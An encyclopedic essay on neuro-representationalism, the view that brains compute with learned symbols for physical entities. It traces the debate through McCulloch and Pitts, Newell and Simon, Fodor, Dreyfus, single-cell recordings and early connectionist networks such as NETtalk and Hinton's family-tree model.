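# Neuro-representationalism: the claim that the brain computes with symbols for real things, and its use in interpreting artificial neural networks

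## What neuro-representationalism claims

Neuro-representationalism, a position in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science about how brains relate to the world, combines three claims. The realism claim is that the entities natural science posits, such as photons, wavelengths and forces, exist independently of any mind. The symbol claim is that the brain learns symbols for those entities and computes by operating on them. The experience claim is that a person perceives a model made by the brain, not the world itself. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) grouped the three claims under this name in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, which opposes the position. They also argued that researchers in deep learning, the branch of computing behind current image and language software, read the same position into artificial neural networks.

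When a driver stops at a red traffic light, a physicist can describe the event as light with a wavelength of about 630 nanometres travelling from a lamp to an eye. A neuroscientist can describe it as a neural code, in which the retinal cells most sensitive to long wavelengths respond more strongly than their neighbours, and a pattern of firing carries the difference along the optic nerve to the visual cortex. The driver would just say that the light is red. Anyone can accept all three descriptions without accepting neuro-representationalism, which is a theory of how they fit together. It holds that the radiation is there whether or not anyone looks, that some part of the firing pattern is a symbol for it, that the brain uses this symbol to compute the decision to brake, and that the redness belongs to the brain's model and not to the lamp. *Brain, Mind, World* (Zahavi, 2018) quotes the philosopher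 Thomas Metzinger, who calls the evening sky colourless and locates the pink of the sunset in a model inside the brain.

### Representation, vehicle and content

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. For example, if low sun makes a signal's unlit red lamp look lit, the driver's visual system enters the state it normally enters for a red light, and the driver brakes unnecessarily. The state is mistaken because it stands for a red light, even though sunlight caused it. If every state stood for whatever caused it, no state could be mistaken, and there would be little point in calling any of them representations.

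Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, such as a pattern of neural firing. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as that the light ahead is red. A neuroscientist can measure a firing pattern's location, duration and voltage without knowing what it represents. The content has none of these properties, but it can be false. A firing pattern can also represent a red light without being red itself. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, uses this distinction to separate the representations of cognitive science from the "ideas" of Descartes, Locke and Hume. Those philosophers used introspection to tell ideas apart by their contents, whereas cognitive scientists can tell vehicles apart by their formal, functional or physical properties.

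Varying reliably with something is not quite enough to represent it. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, and a faulty thermometer gives a false reading, but nothing in the thermometer uses that reading. The manufacturer and whoever looks at the scale supply the standard by which it counts as false. A thermostat comes closer because its reading switches a boiler on and off, although an engineer still decided what the device is for. The driver's firing pattern comes closer still, since it moves the driver's own foot. If a pattern in the visual cortex varied with wavelength but only an experimenter with an electrode ever used it, it would be no more a representation than the thermometer's reading, because the brain itself would not use it.

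Even when a state clearly represents something, it can be hard to say what. Different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same response in the retina, so the firing pattern in a driver who sees a red light does not correspond to a single wavelength. The pattern might represent a range of wavelengths, a red lamp, or the instruction to stop. Neuro-representationalism requires that it represent an entity of natural science, which is a much more specific claim than that the brain represents its surroundings.

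### What makes a representation a symbol

A symbol is only one kind of representation. According to Drayson, cognitive scientists variously characterise representations as syntactically structured symbols, activation patterns distributed across networks, and the electrochemical signals of neural populations. Showing that the brain represents the traffic light therefore does not show that it contains a symbol for the traffic light.

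The Turing machine, an abstract computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, shows most clearly what a symbol is. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding a mark such as 0 or 1, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Suppose a programmer decides that a 1 in cell 7 means "the light is red" and a 1 in cell 12 means "brake", and writes rules that make the machine put a 1 in cell 12 when it finds a 1 in cell 7. The machine would run in exactly the same way if the programmer had decided that these marks meant "it is raining" and "open the umbrella", because the rules depend only on the marks and not on the meanings the programmer gives them.

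In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the artificial intelligence pioneers Newell and Simon looked for more than this. They observed that Turing's model has, on the surface, no concept of a symbol that designates anything, because its data are just strings of zeros and ones. They dated that concept to 1956 and the invention of list processing, a programming technique in which a stored item can hold the address of another structure, so the machine itself can get from the symbol to what it names. They said that an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. By this definition, a 1 in cell 7 designates the traffic light only if somebody connects the machine to a camera or a brake.

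Four criteria summarize what the symbol claim requires of a state in a brain or a network. They draw on several works, none of which gives the list in this form.

1. *The symbol is separable from the rest of the state.* This comes from Newell and Simon, for whom symbols are physical patterns that occur as components of larger expressions. One can point to cell 7 and leave out the other cells.
2. *It stands for one thing.* Newell and Simon's notion of designation supplies the "stands for". The "one" is stricter than anything in their definition, and it reflects the one-to-one mapping between symbol and entity that Beckmann and colleagues ascribe to cognitivism.
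3. *It keeps its content in new combinations.* Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), made this the heart of their case for symbols. They observed that the ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think related ones. A driver who can think that a red car is passing a green light can also think that a green car is passing a red light, and "red" means the same in both.
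4. *Rules operate on it, and they depend on its form.* Newell and Simon supply the processes that turn expressions into other expressions, and Fodor and Pylyshyn require those processes to respond to the structure of an expression. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad stated the restriction most sharply in 1990: in a formal symbol system the rules go by the shapes of the tokens and never by their meanings.

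Harnad drew attention to the restriction because it leaves the source of meaning unexplained. If the rules never use meaning, and if (as Newell and Simon held) any symbol can designate anything, then the meaning has to come from somewhere else. In a computer it comes from the programmer, but a brain has no programmer. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) formulates it as the question of how a system's internal states can be meaningful in themselves, regardless of how outsiders interpret them. Harnad's illustration was a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each word leads only to more words. He thought the problem solvable, and *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) describes his proposal to put a learning network between the sensory data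 and the formal system. The word "learns" in the symbol claim has a similar purpose, since learning is supposed to give the brain's symbols their meaning, as the programmer does for the symbols on the tape.

A state can meet some of the criteria and fail others. For example, a neuron that fired only for red traffic lights and directly triggered braking would be separable and would stand for one thing. But if the brain could never combine it with anything else to represent "the light was red a moment ago" or "the light is not red", it would be more like a trigger than a symbol.

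### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. In a network that detects red traffic lights in camera images, the input layer holds the colour values of the pixels and the output layer holds a score for each possible answer. Between them are the hidden layers, of which a "deep" network has several. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. For example, a unit with weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 on a pixel's red, green and blue values gives 0.75 for a reddish pixel (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and 0 for a white one (1, 1, 1). These results, called activations, are computed anew for each image, while the weights stay fixed once training is over. To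 train a network, engineers usually start with random weights, run many labelled images through it, measure the error with a formula called the loss function, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The standard method for calculating those directions is backpropagation. After enough rounds the network may do the task well, and only the weights are kept from training.

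The engineers decide what the network's inputs and outputs mean but, unlike with cell 7 of the tape, they don't decide what the numbers in between mean. The unit in the example responds to red pixels, whether they belong to a traffic light, a brake light or a tomato. It might stand for redness, or for a traffic light together with a few thousand other units, or it might stand for nothing and merely take part in a calculation that gives the right output. In what connectionists call a distributed representation, many units together represent a thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. Connectionism, the research programme that explains thought by networks of this sort, grew up as a rival to the symbol claim. Fodor and Pylyshyn, its best-known critics, disagreed with connectionists about symbols but insisted that connectionists believed in representations just as much as they themselves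 did.

### Two kinds of realism

The word "realism" causes confusion in this debate because philosophers use it for two independent questions. The first, which the realism claim addresses, is whether the things represented are real, for example whether photons and their wavelengths exist apart from anyone's theories and perceptions. The second is whether the representations are real, that is, whether brains contain states that stand for things or whether talk of such states is only a convenient way for scientists to organise their data.

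On the standard view of realism about neural representations, as Drayson describes it, scientists should believe that representations exist if and only if the explanations in their best-supported theories require them. Some philosophers have argued that neuroscientists already observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, and so need no theory to tell them that representations exist. Drayson replies that a recording from a neuron shows neural activity, and that it takes a theory to say which activity represents anything.

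Realism about physical things and realism about neural representations are independent. A physicist can be certain about wavelengths and doubt that brains represent anything. Fodor and Pylyshyn call people who do without representations in psychology "eliminativists", and most eliminativists accept physics. Someone can also believe in neural representations and treat the photon as a device for predicting measurements. The realism claim presupposes nothing about brains, but the symbol claim and the experience claim both presuppose realism about representations, since a brain cannot compute with symbols it does not have and nobody can perceive a model that does not exist.

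### From cognitivism to neuro-representationalism

Beckmann and colleagues present neuro-representationalism as a descendant of cognitivism, a research programme that began in the 1950s and explains thought as rule-governed operations on symbols. They compare the two views on three questions.

| Question | Cognitivism | Neuro-representationalism |
|---|---|---|
| What is the world? | An external reality that exists independently of our cognition | The physical world, made up of the entities that science discovers |
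| What is a representation? | A symbol that stands for an entity in the world | A symbol that the brain has learned and that encodes such an entity |
| What is the mind? | A system that carries out cognitive processes by rule-based operations | Neural computations on representations, together with conscious experience, whose content comes only from the representations |

The change in the first row is larger than it looks. A cognitivist can let the world contain traffic lights and traffic laws, so the symbol in the driver's head can simply mean "red light". For the neuro-representationalist, the world is the one physics describes, so the symbol has to connect with radiation. In the second row, a learning brain replaces the programmer. The third row adds consciousness, which cognitivism, as the table presents it, doesn't cover. For the neuro-representationalist, the driver's experience of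 red consists of what the brain's representations contain.

Few people have called themselves neuro-representationalists. The label comes mostly from critics, including Zahavi, who used it for a view of experience that he found in Metzinger, the neuroscientist Chris Frith and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. The exception is the neuroscientist Pennartz, who uses the name, without the hyphen, for his own theory of consciousness in *What is neurorepresentationalism?* (2022). The critics also define the position differently. Zahavi criticizes the claim that we experience a model made by the brain, and his description of the view doesn't involve symbols. Beckmann and colleagues define it in their opening summary as realism about scientific entities plus symbols in the brain. Their introduction keeps the realism but replaces the symbols with a brain-made model that we experience, and only their main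 exposition includes all three. It is probably best to treat the full combination as a reconstruction of assumptions that are often held together, and to check which of them each supposed adherent accepts.

### Holding one claim without the others

The realism claim is the easiest to hold without the others, since most working physicists presumably do. Even some philosophical opponents of neuro-representationalism can accept it. Phenomenology describes experience from the first person and suspends the question of an external world. Beckmann and colleagues, who are phenomenologists, allow that it is compatible with a moderate scientific realism, on which scientists discover real features of the world and make true statements about them. They reject only the further idea that the scientific picture is complete. Such a phenomenologist can accept that the light has a wavelength of 630 nanometres,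 but deny both that the driver's brain contains a symbol for that wavelength and that the driver sees a model.

Fodor and Pylyshyn make the symbol claim without the experience claim. They argue from the way thoughts come in related families, and a reader can accept every step and still think that the driver sees the lamp itself, with symbols as part of the machinery that makes seeing possible. The symbol claim does not require the realism claim either. It refers to symbols for scientific entities, but a symbol can stand for something that does not exist. Eighteenth-century chemists thought and wrote about phlogiston, a substance they supposed burning bodies released, and if their brains computed with symbols, one of those symbols stood for a substance that never existed. A sceptic about photons can say the same about the symbol for photons in the driver's head.

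Pennartz holds the experience claim without basing it on symbols. He understands conscious experience as a rich, spatially extended representation of the body and environment that brain systems construct as a best guess, although we seem to perceive reality directly. He draws his models from deep neural networks and from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when a prediction fails. Frith also holds the experience claim but relies little on the realism claim. According to Zahavi, Frith thinks it does not matter whether the brain's model describes reality truthfully, so long as it allows prediction and control.

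The philosopher Andy Clark starts from the same theory of the predicting brain but rejects the experience claim. Zahavi reports that, for Clark, the brain's internal processing gives a perceiver access to the world, and it is a mistake to say that the perceiver is aware of an internal representation instead. So two people can fully agree on the neuroscience of the red light and still disagree about whether the driver sees it.

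## Symbols in the mind, then in the brain (1943–1990)

The idea that thinking consists of operations on symbols came from logic, and most of its early defenders saw no need to look for the symbols in the brain. Meanwhile, physiologists recorded from single nerve cells and described what made them fire, usually without calling the firing a symbol for anything. Neuro-representationalism requires combining these two lines of work, by identifying the symbols with activity in the brain.

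### A neuron as a proposition

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described networks of neurons in the notation of formal logic. They based this on the fact that a neuron either fires or stays silent, much as a proposition is either true or false. They treated each neuron's firing as the assertion that its proper stimulus is present. In their simplified model, time passes in steps, each the time a signal takes to cross from one neuron to the next. A neuron fires if enough of its inputs were active one step earlier, but a single active inhibitory input prevents it from firing. The connections between neurons never change.

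Suppose a neuron C has inputs from two others, A and B. A fires when the light ahead is red, and B fires when the car is moving. If C needs two active inputs, it fires only when both conditions held a step earlier, so its firing means "the light was red and the car was moving". If C needs only one active input, its firing means "the light was red or the car was moving". If B instead fires when a police officer waves the car through, and B inhibits C, then C's firing means "the light was red and the car was not waved through".

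| A fires | B fires | C needs two inputs (A and B) | C needs one input (A or B) | C needs one input, B inhibits (A and not B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | silent | silent | silent |
| yes | no | silent | fires | fires |
| no | yes | silent | fires | silent |
| yes | yes | fires | fires | silent |

McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such units can realise any formula of this kind that is false when all its parts are false. This restriction is needed because none of their neurons fires without input. They added that a network with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

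Their example was an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for only a moment, but feels cold from the start if it stays. In their network, the neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor was active in both of the last two steps. The neuron for warmth fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. So when a touch activates the cold receptor for a single step, the neuron for cold never fires, and the neuron for warmth fires three steps later. (The rule for warmth also predicts a flash of warmth whenever a long contact with something cold ends, which they don't mention.) They concluded that perception depends on the structure of the net as well as on the world. Every sensation is activity in the net, and that activity is never enough to work out exactly what happened at the receptors. This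 comes close to the experience claim, though they did not say that a person perceives a model.

A McCulloch-Pitts neuron meets three of the four symbol criteria. It is separate from its neighbours, it stands for one proposition, and what the network does with it depends only on whether it fires. It fails on recombination because one neuron carries a whole proposition. A neuron for "a red car is passing a green light" and a neuron for "a green car is passing a red light" share no part that means "red". Feeding both from shared neurons for "red", "green", "car" and "light" would not help, since either scene would activate all four.

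Beckmann and colleagues count the 1943 paper among the sources of connectionism. This is fair given the paper's units, although those units do not learn. In their proofs, McCulloch and Pitts replaced any network that learns with an equivalent fixed one, and they warned that the equivalence did not explain learning.

### Symbols without neurons

Newell and Simon described intelligence in terms of symbols, without reference to neurons. They defined a "physical symbol system" as a machine that transforms expressions made of symbols. Some of these expressions designate processes that the machine can carry out, as a computer runs a stored program. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that people can organise a large enough symbol system to behave intelligently. By "necessary"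 they meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. This would include human brains, although Newell and Simon did not study them.

Newell and Simon thought of their hypothesis as an empirical law, like the germ theory of disease. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs, such as chess programs that had progressed from merely legal play to competing with serious amateurs. They relied on psychology to argue for necessity. Researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems and wrote programs to model what they did, and many of the basic mechanisms of the General Problem Solver came from such transcripts. This is fairly weak support, because a system of a different kind might go through the same steps, and because people who think aloud have to report their steps in words. Newell and Simon also cited the lack of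 competitors, saying that behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had never shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. That argument stopped working in the 1980s, when the connectionists built a competitor.

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner language with its own vocabulary and grammar, separate from English or any other spoken language. In his view, believing that the light is red means having an inner sentence with that meaning that plays the right role in one's reasoning.

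One argument for this starts from the productivity of thought, meaning that there is no longest thought. A driver can think that the light is red, that the cyclist believes the light is red, that the officer doubts that the cyclist believes it, and so on until memory runs out. A finite brain cannot store every possible thought separately, but it can store words and a rule for combining them. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, one rule produces 100 million thoughts of the form "the cyclist sees the lorry". Fodor concluded that thoughts are built from recurring parts by rules that depend on how the parts are arranged.

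The argument's weak point is its premise that people can have infinitely many thoughts. Nobody ever has, so the argument depends on what people could think with unlimited memory, and a critic can refuse to speculate about that. Fodor and Pylyshyn later argued from the way thoughts come in related families, which doesn't require assuming unlimited memory. Fodor also agrees with neuro-representationalists only in part, because they say that the brain learns its symbols. In his view, people learn a new word by testing hypotheses about what it means, and they can only frame those hypotheses if their inner language can already express the meaning, so the basic symbols must be innate.

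Fodor, Newell and Simon did not think they were neglecting evidence by leaving out neurons. A programmer can describe a chess program completely without mentioning transistors, and the same program runs on machines with very different circuits. McCulloch and Pitts had already noticed that indefinitely many differently wired networks realise any given formula. Fodor compared psychology with economics. People pay with banknotes, cheques or strings of shells, and the physics of paper and shells doesn't help an economist find the laws of payment. A belief might likewise occur in differently built brains, or in a machine, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisability. If so, the laws of belief concern how a system is organised, and neuroscientists can only discover how one species implements that organisation.

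Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, accepted that a mental state might have a different physical basis in another creature, such as a Martian, but denied that this prevents neuroscience from explaining it. They argued that showing which neural configuration a mental state amounts to in a given species explains that state for that species. They also doubted the comparison with software, because learning changes the brain's "hardware".

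### Skill and stored rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who drew on the phenomenologists Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, objected that skilled people don't need stored symbols. He first attacked symbolic artificial intelligence at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and in *Mind over Machine* (1986) he and his brother Stuart described how people learn to drive. A beginner watches the speedometer and changes gear at the speed the instructor specified. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the car and often cannot state any rule. According to the Dreyfuses, the experienced driver has discarded the rules, as a cyclist discards training wheels, rather than storing them unconsciously.

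Dreyfus also argued that people cannot act on rules alone. "Stop at a red light" does not apply when the signal is broken or an ambulance needs the space. Rules for these exceptions will have exceptions too, so at some point the driver has to grasp the situation without consulting a rule. His favourite evidence was a chess experiment in which he and his brother asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, though the adding must have left him little attention for working through rules.

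Cognitivists replied that people can follow rules without being aware of them, as they do with the grammar of their language, and that on a computational theory nearly all of the mind's operations are unconscious. They answered the regress of rules by pointing out that a computer's circuits carry out its most basic instructions without looking up a further rule, and that the brain could have basic operations of the same sort. As for chess, Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master could replace most of the pieces and a beginner only a few, but the master's advantage nearly vanished when the pieces were placed at random. Simon thought expertise consisted largely of a huge store of familiar patterns, each linked to a plausible response. People recognize such patterns quickly, which might explain how Kaplan could add numbers while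 he played.

The reply is a good defence, but it doesn't establish that the expert has symbols. Chase and Simon's result shows that chess masters have learned patterns. Dreyfus had no need to deny this, and a network that stores only weights can also learn to respond to familiar patterns. Dreyfus's descriptions of effortless driving, however, cannot rule out symbols at work below awareness. Both sides were using what drivers do and report to argue about what happens inside their heads.

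### Recordings from single cells

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and Humberto Maturana, together with McCulloch and Pitts, published recordings from the frog's optic nerve in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They moved objects in front of the animal and found that some nerve fibres responded to edges, some to moving edges and some to dimming, so the nerve transmitted much more than the brightness of each point. Another group of fibres responded to small dark objects moving within one part of the visual field, and the researchers asked whether there could be a better description of a system for detecting a bug within reach.

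In the same year David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported on the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Cells there hardly responded to diffuse light but fired strongly for a bar or an edge at a particular angle, which varied from cell to cell. In 1962 they distinguished simple cells, which respond only to an edge at a particular spot, from complex cells, which tolerate some variation in its position. They suggested that each simple cell combines inputs from a row of cells that respond to spots of light, and that complex cells combine inputs from simple cells. This gave later theorists a picture of vision as a hierarchy in which each stage responds to more elaborate patterns than the last.

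John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky (1971) recorded from cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, while rats moved freely on a platform. A few cells fired mainly when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing a particular direction. They suggested that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a spatial map. Such "place cells" are harder to explain as reactions to a stimulus than edge cells are, because being in a place is not a single sight, sound or smell.

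Horace Barlow (1972) turned such findings into a general theory, which he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. He proposed that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the brain's many high-level neurons, and that each of these neurons corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for. He did not think that one supreme cell represents the whole scene. But three years before Fodor's book, he had given the single neuron the role that a word has in Fodor's inner language.

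The evidence that each cell has one meaning was weaker than the comparison with words suggests. Sejnowski (1987) pointed out that a single neuron rarely responds to only one feature and that most are broadly tuned. An edge cell's firing also depends on contrast, so a faint edge at the preferred angle and a strong edge at a slightly different angle can produce the same response. He described a cortical neuron's firing rate as indicating the probability that the stimulus lies within a region of a many-dimensional space.

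In *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, David Marr argued that describing cells was not enough. He distinguished three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. For example, it locates sharp changes in brightness because these often mark the boundaries of objects. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system does this, for instance by blurring the image slightly and then marking where brightness changes fastest. The level of implementation covers the cells or circuits that carry this out. Marr remarked that even finding a cell that fires only for one's grandmother would not explain why or how the brain had produced such a cell.

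Marr mattered for the symbol claim because he described early vision as building symbolic descriptions. The first, the "primal sketch", lists edges, bars and blobs with their positions, orientations and contrasts. After Marr, it was easy to interpret Hubel and Wiesel's cells as entries in such a list.

### From a response to a symbol

A recording can show that a cell fires more for edges than for the other things the experimenter tried. Calling that firing a symbol requires three further claims that do not follow from the recording: that the cell's function is to detect edges, that its firing therefore represents an edge, and that the rest of the brain computes with this firing as it would with a word or a mark on a tape.

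Churchland and Sejnowski argued that inferring what a cell is for from what it responds to is "untenable". Their evidence was an artificial network that Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski had built. Lehky and Sejnowski trained it on shaded images of simple curved surfaces until it could work out how strongly and in which direction each surface curved, wherever the light came from. When they probed the hidden units with bars of light, many preferred bars at a certain angle, much like the simple cells of a cat. A physiologist who recorded from these units without knowing about the training would have called them edge detectors, but the network used them to compute curvature. Churchland and Sejnowski concluded that one also has to know a cell's projective field, meaning which other cells it influences and how. The network shows only that the inference can fail, so the cat's cells might still detect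 edges.

The recordings leave most of the symbol criteria untested. An electrode can isolate one cell, but that doesn't show that the brain treats the cell's activity as a separate item. Testing whether the activity keeps its content in new combinations requires presenting the same edge in many different scenes, and the classic experiments mostly used one bar or one spot at a time. Whether rules operate on the activity depends on what happens downstream, and Hubel and Wiesel's cats were anaesthetised, so the cells had no behaviour to affect. The same gap affects attributions of content in general. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on mental representation notes that many researchers take place cells to represent places and not, say, days of the week, but that philosophers are still looking for a principled way to assign such contents.

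### Concept cells and action symbols

Two later sets of recordings come closer to what the symbol claim requires. One set, reported in 2005 by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, came from people with epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, one cell fired for various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for the other people, animals and buildings in the set. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Because the name looks nothing like the face, this "concept cell" seems to respond to the person rather than to a visual pattern. This is much better evidence that a cell stands for one thing than edge cells provide, although the patients saw only around a hundred pictures and nobody knows what else would have made the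 cells fire. The evidence for recombination is weaker. The Aniston cell barely responded to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, whereas the word "Aniston" means the same person whoever she is with.

The most direct search for symbols in an animal brain is recent. In 2026 Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues, in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, described two macaques that had learned to trace figures on a touchscreen for juice. With practice, each monkey settled on its own characteristic stroke for each simple shape. The researchers then tested whether these strokes behave like symbols:

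- When they changed the size or position of a shape, the monkeys still used the same stroke.
- When they showed a figure halfway between two familiar shapes, the monkeys drew one of the familiar strokes or the other, and sometimes switched between the two from one trial to the next.
- When they showed complex figures that the monkeys had never seen, more than 74 per cent of the strokes matched the monkey's own repertoire, and fewer than 21 per cent matched the other monkey's.

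Electrodes in eight regions of the frontal cortex recorded the neurons' activity during the task. In one region, the ventral premotor cortex, the activity followed the same pattern as the behaviour. While a monkey planned a stroke, the activity depended on which stroke it would make and very little on the stroke's location or size. When a figure was ambiguous, the activity differed according to which stroke the monkey was about to choose, even though the picture was the same. Just before a given stroke, the activity was similar whether the stroke stood alone or was part of a complex figure. The other seven regions showed these properties more weakly or not at all.

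This is good evidence that a brain can have discrete, reusable codes that keep their identity in new combinations. But the combinations are sequences of strokes, and the task did not require the monkey to hold several symbols in one structured state, as the thought of a red car passing a green light does. Tian and colleagues also only recorded the activity. They did not change it to see whether the monkey would then draw a different stroke.

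It is still unclear whether rules operate on these codes. Tian (2025) described the composition of symbols by syntactic rules as ongoing work. A preprint abstract, *Neural representation of action grammar structure in primate frontal cortex* (2026), reports a first result. Monkeys learned to draw all the shapes of one type, then all of a second, then all of a third, however many there were of each, and they succeeded on the first attempt at new problems. Activity in the frontal cortex encoded which type of shape the monkey was on and its abstract role in the sequence. The brain could be applying a rule to symbols, or only keeping track of its place in a routine. In Rockefeller University's *The neural basis of thought symbols identified for the first time*, Winrich Freiwald, the senior researcher, compares the ventral premotor cortex to a "mental typewriter". That comparison may also fit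 the uncertainty about rules, since a typewriter supplies reusable characters but no grammar.

The macaques' codes pose a further difficulty for neuro-representationalism because they stand for the monkeys' own movements, not for anything like a wavelength, and each monkey invented its own set.

### Churchland and Sejnowski against sentences in the head

Beckmann and colleagues cite Churchland and Sejnowski's 1990 chapter as a source for neuro-representationalism. The chapter defends neural representation but argues against symbols of the kind Fodor had in mind.

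Churchland and Sejnowski argued that the brain does not work like a conventional computer. People can recognise an object in about half a second, and a neuron needs roughly 5 milliseconds for each step. That leaves time for about 100 steps in a row, far too few for a conventional program. This counts against programs that do one thing at a time, but a system could in principle perform many symbolic operations at once. The brain also seems to store information in the connections between the same neurons that process it, whereas a computer keeps each item at an address, apart from the processor. As a result, brain damage tends to blur memories rather than delete them one by one.

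Churchland and Sejnowski also asked how animals and infants think. If thought requires an inner language, either these creatures have one, for which they saw no evidence, or human thought evolved without precursors. The macaque recordings now make the first option a little less implausible, although Tian and colleagues caution that the monkeys' symbols may lack features of human language such as recursive syntax.

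The chapter's example of representation without symbols was NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained by backpropagation to pronounce English text. It had 309 units, 80 of them hidden. To see how it organised what it had learned, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activity of the hidden units for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". Typically about 15 of the 80 units were highly active for a given pairing, and each unit took part in several. The patterns for vowels formed one cluster and those for consonants another. The same clusters appeared when they retrained the network from different random weights, even though the individual units behaved differently. Churchland and Sejnowski inferred that the representations belong to groups of units, and they described the network as working without symbols or rules.

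NETtalk clearly has no single unit that stands for the hard "c". It is harder to tell from this analysis whether the network has a symbol in some looser sense. The recombination criterion requires the pattern for the hard "c" to stay the same from one word to the next, and an average over many words hides whether it does. Churchland and Sejnowski mention that work on individual inputs was under way.

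On the other two claims they were more cautious than the citation suggests. They wrote that, as far as anyone can tell, there is an external reality and people come to represent it. But they described the business of science as truth "or perhaps empirical adequacy", which a committed scientific realist would be unlikely to add. They also held, following Kant, that people know both the world and their own minds only through concepts and theories. Someone can accept this view about knowledge while denying that what a person perceives is a model in the brain.

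They also left open the possibility that the brain uses symbols. They suggested that neuroscientists first work out the simpler representations involved in seeing and moving, and hoped that this would eventually explain how a person who learns a language comes to have symbols in a network of neurons.

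## The dispute over symbols in connectionist networks (1986–1995)

In the networks of McCulloch and Pitts, the designers decided which proposition each neuron represented, so nobody had to search for symbols. In the 1980s, researchers began to train networks with hidden layers by backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). The hidden units get their roles from training, not from a designer, so researchers had to look for any symbols they contained. Cognitive scientists and philosophers first argued between 1986 and 1995 over whether such networks contain symbols, and they disagreed even more about what would count as a symbol.

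### Hinton's family trees

The simplest way to represent a set of people in a network is to give each person a separate unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and said it seemed so natural that many people assumed it was the best choice. A distributed representation can instead give similar people similar patterns of activity. This helps a network to generalise, because changing the weights to store a fact about one person also affects the network's answers about similar people. Experimenters had chosen the patterns themselves in earlier demonstrations, but Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, let the network learn them during training.

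Hinton drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people in three generations. With twelve relations, such as father, niece and husband, he could state 104 facts of the form "Colin has father James". The network had to supply the last term when given the first two. It had 24 input units for the first person, one for each name, and 12 for the relation. The 24 units fed into a group of six hidden units, and the 12 into a separate group of six. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each name. Since each name was a single active unit, the input contained no information about whether Colin was young, English or related to anybody.

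Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and tested it on the remaining four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. Eight answers are not many, but a network that had only learned which names tend to go together would have done badly, because during training the first person in each test fact had appeared with other answers and never with the correct one.

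The six hidden units for the first person showed how the network did this. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with intermediate activation for the middle one, and another encoded the branch of the family, though no fact in the training set mentioned either. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar patterns, and facts about one family helped the network with the other. In every test case, the network also slightly activated the matching person in the wrong family.

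None of the six units encoded the first person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The network probably didn't need this information. Each of the twelve relations already determines the sex of the answer (anyone's aunt is a woman), and one of the hidden units for relations encoded only that. Hinton expected that a relation such as "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode the first person's sex.

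Hinton preferred to say only which people activate a unit, even when the unit seemed to mean "old". On his account, each unit divides the people into two sets, and a good division makes the regularities of the domain easy to express. He compared this to chemistry, where grouping substances into acids, bases and salts made it possible to state laws about them. He also noted that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with the network's "laws", which were numerous and statistical and took a lot of computation to apply.

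The generation unit comes close to a symbol in that it is separable and stands for roughly one property. It also keeps its value for Colin whatever relation is in the question, though this is because the wiring gives the six units no input about the relation. But when Colin is the answer rather than the subject, different units represent him on the output side, and the two patterns need not have anything in common. Hinton raised this problem, asking how anyone could know that the John in "John hit Mary" has anything to do with the John in "Mary divorced John". He thought a network could solve it with a standard pattern for each person and a mechanism to translate between that pattern and the role-specific ones, but the family-tree network had neither.

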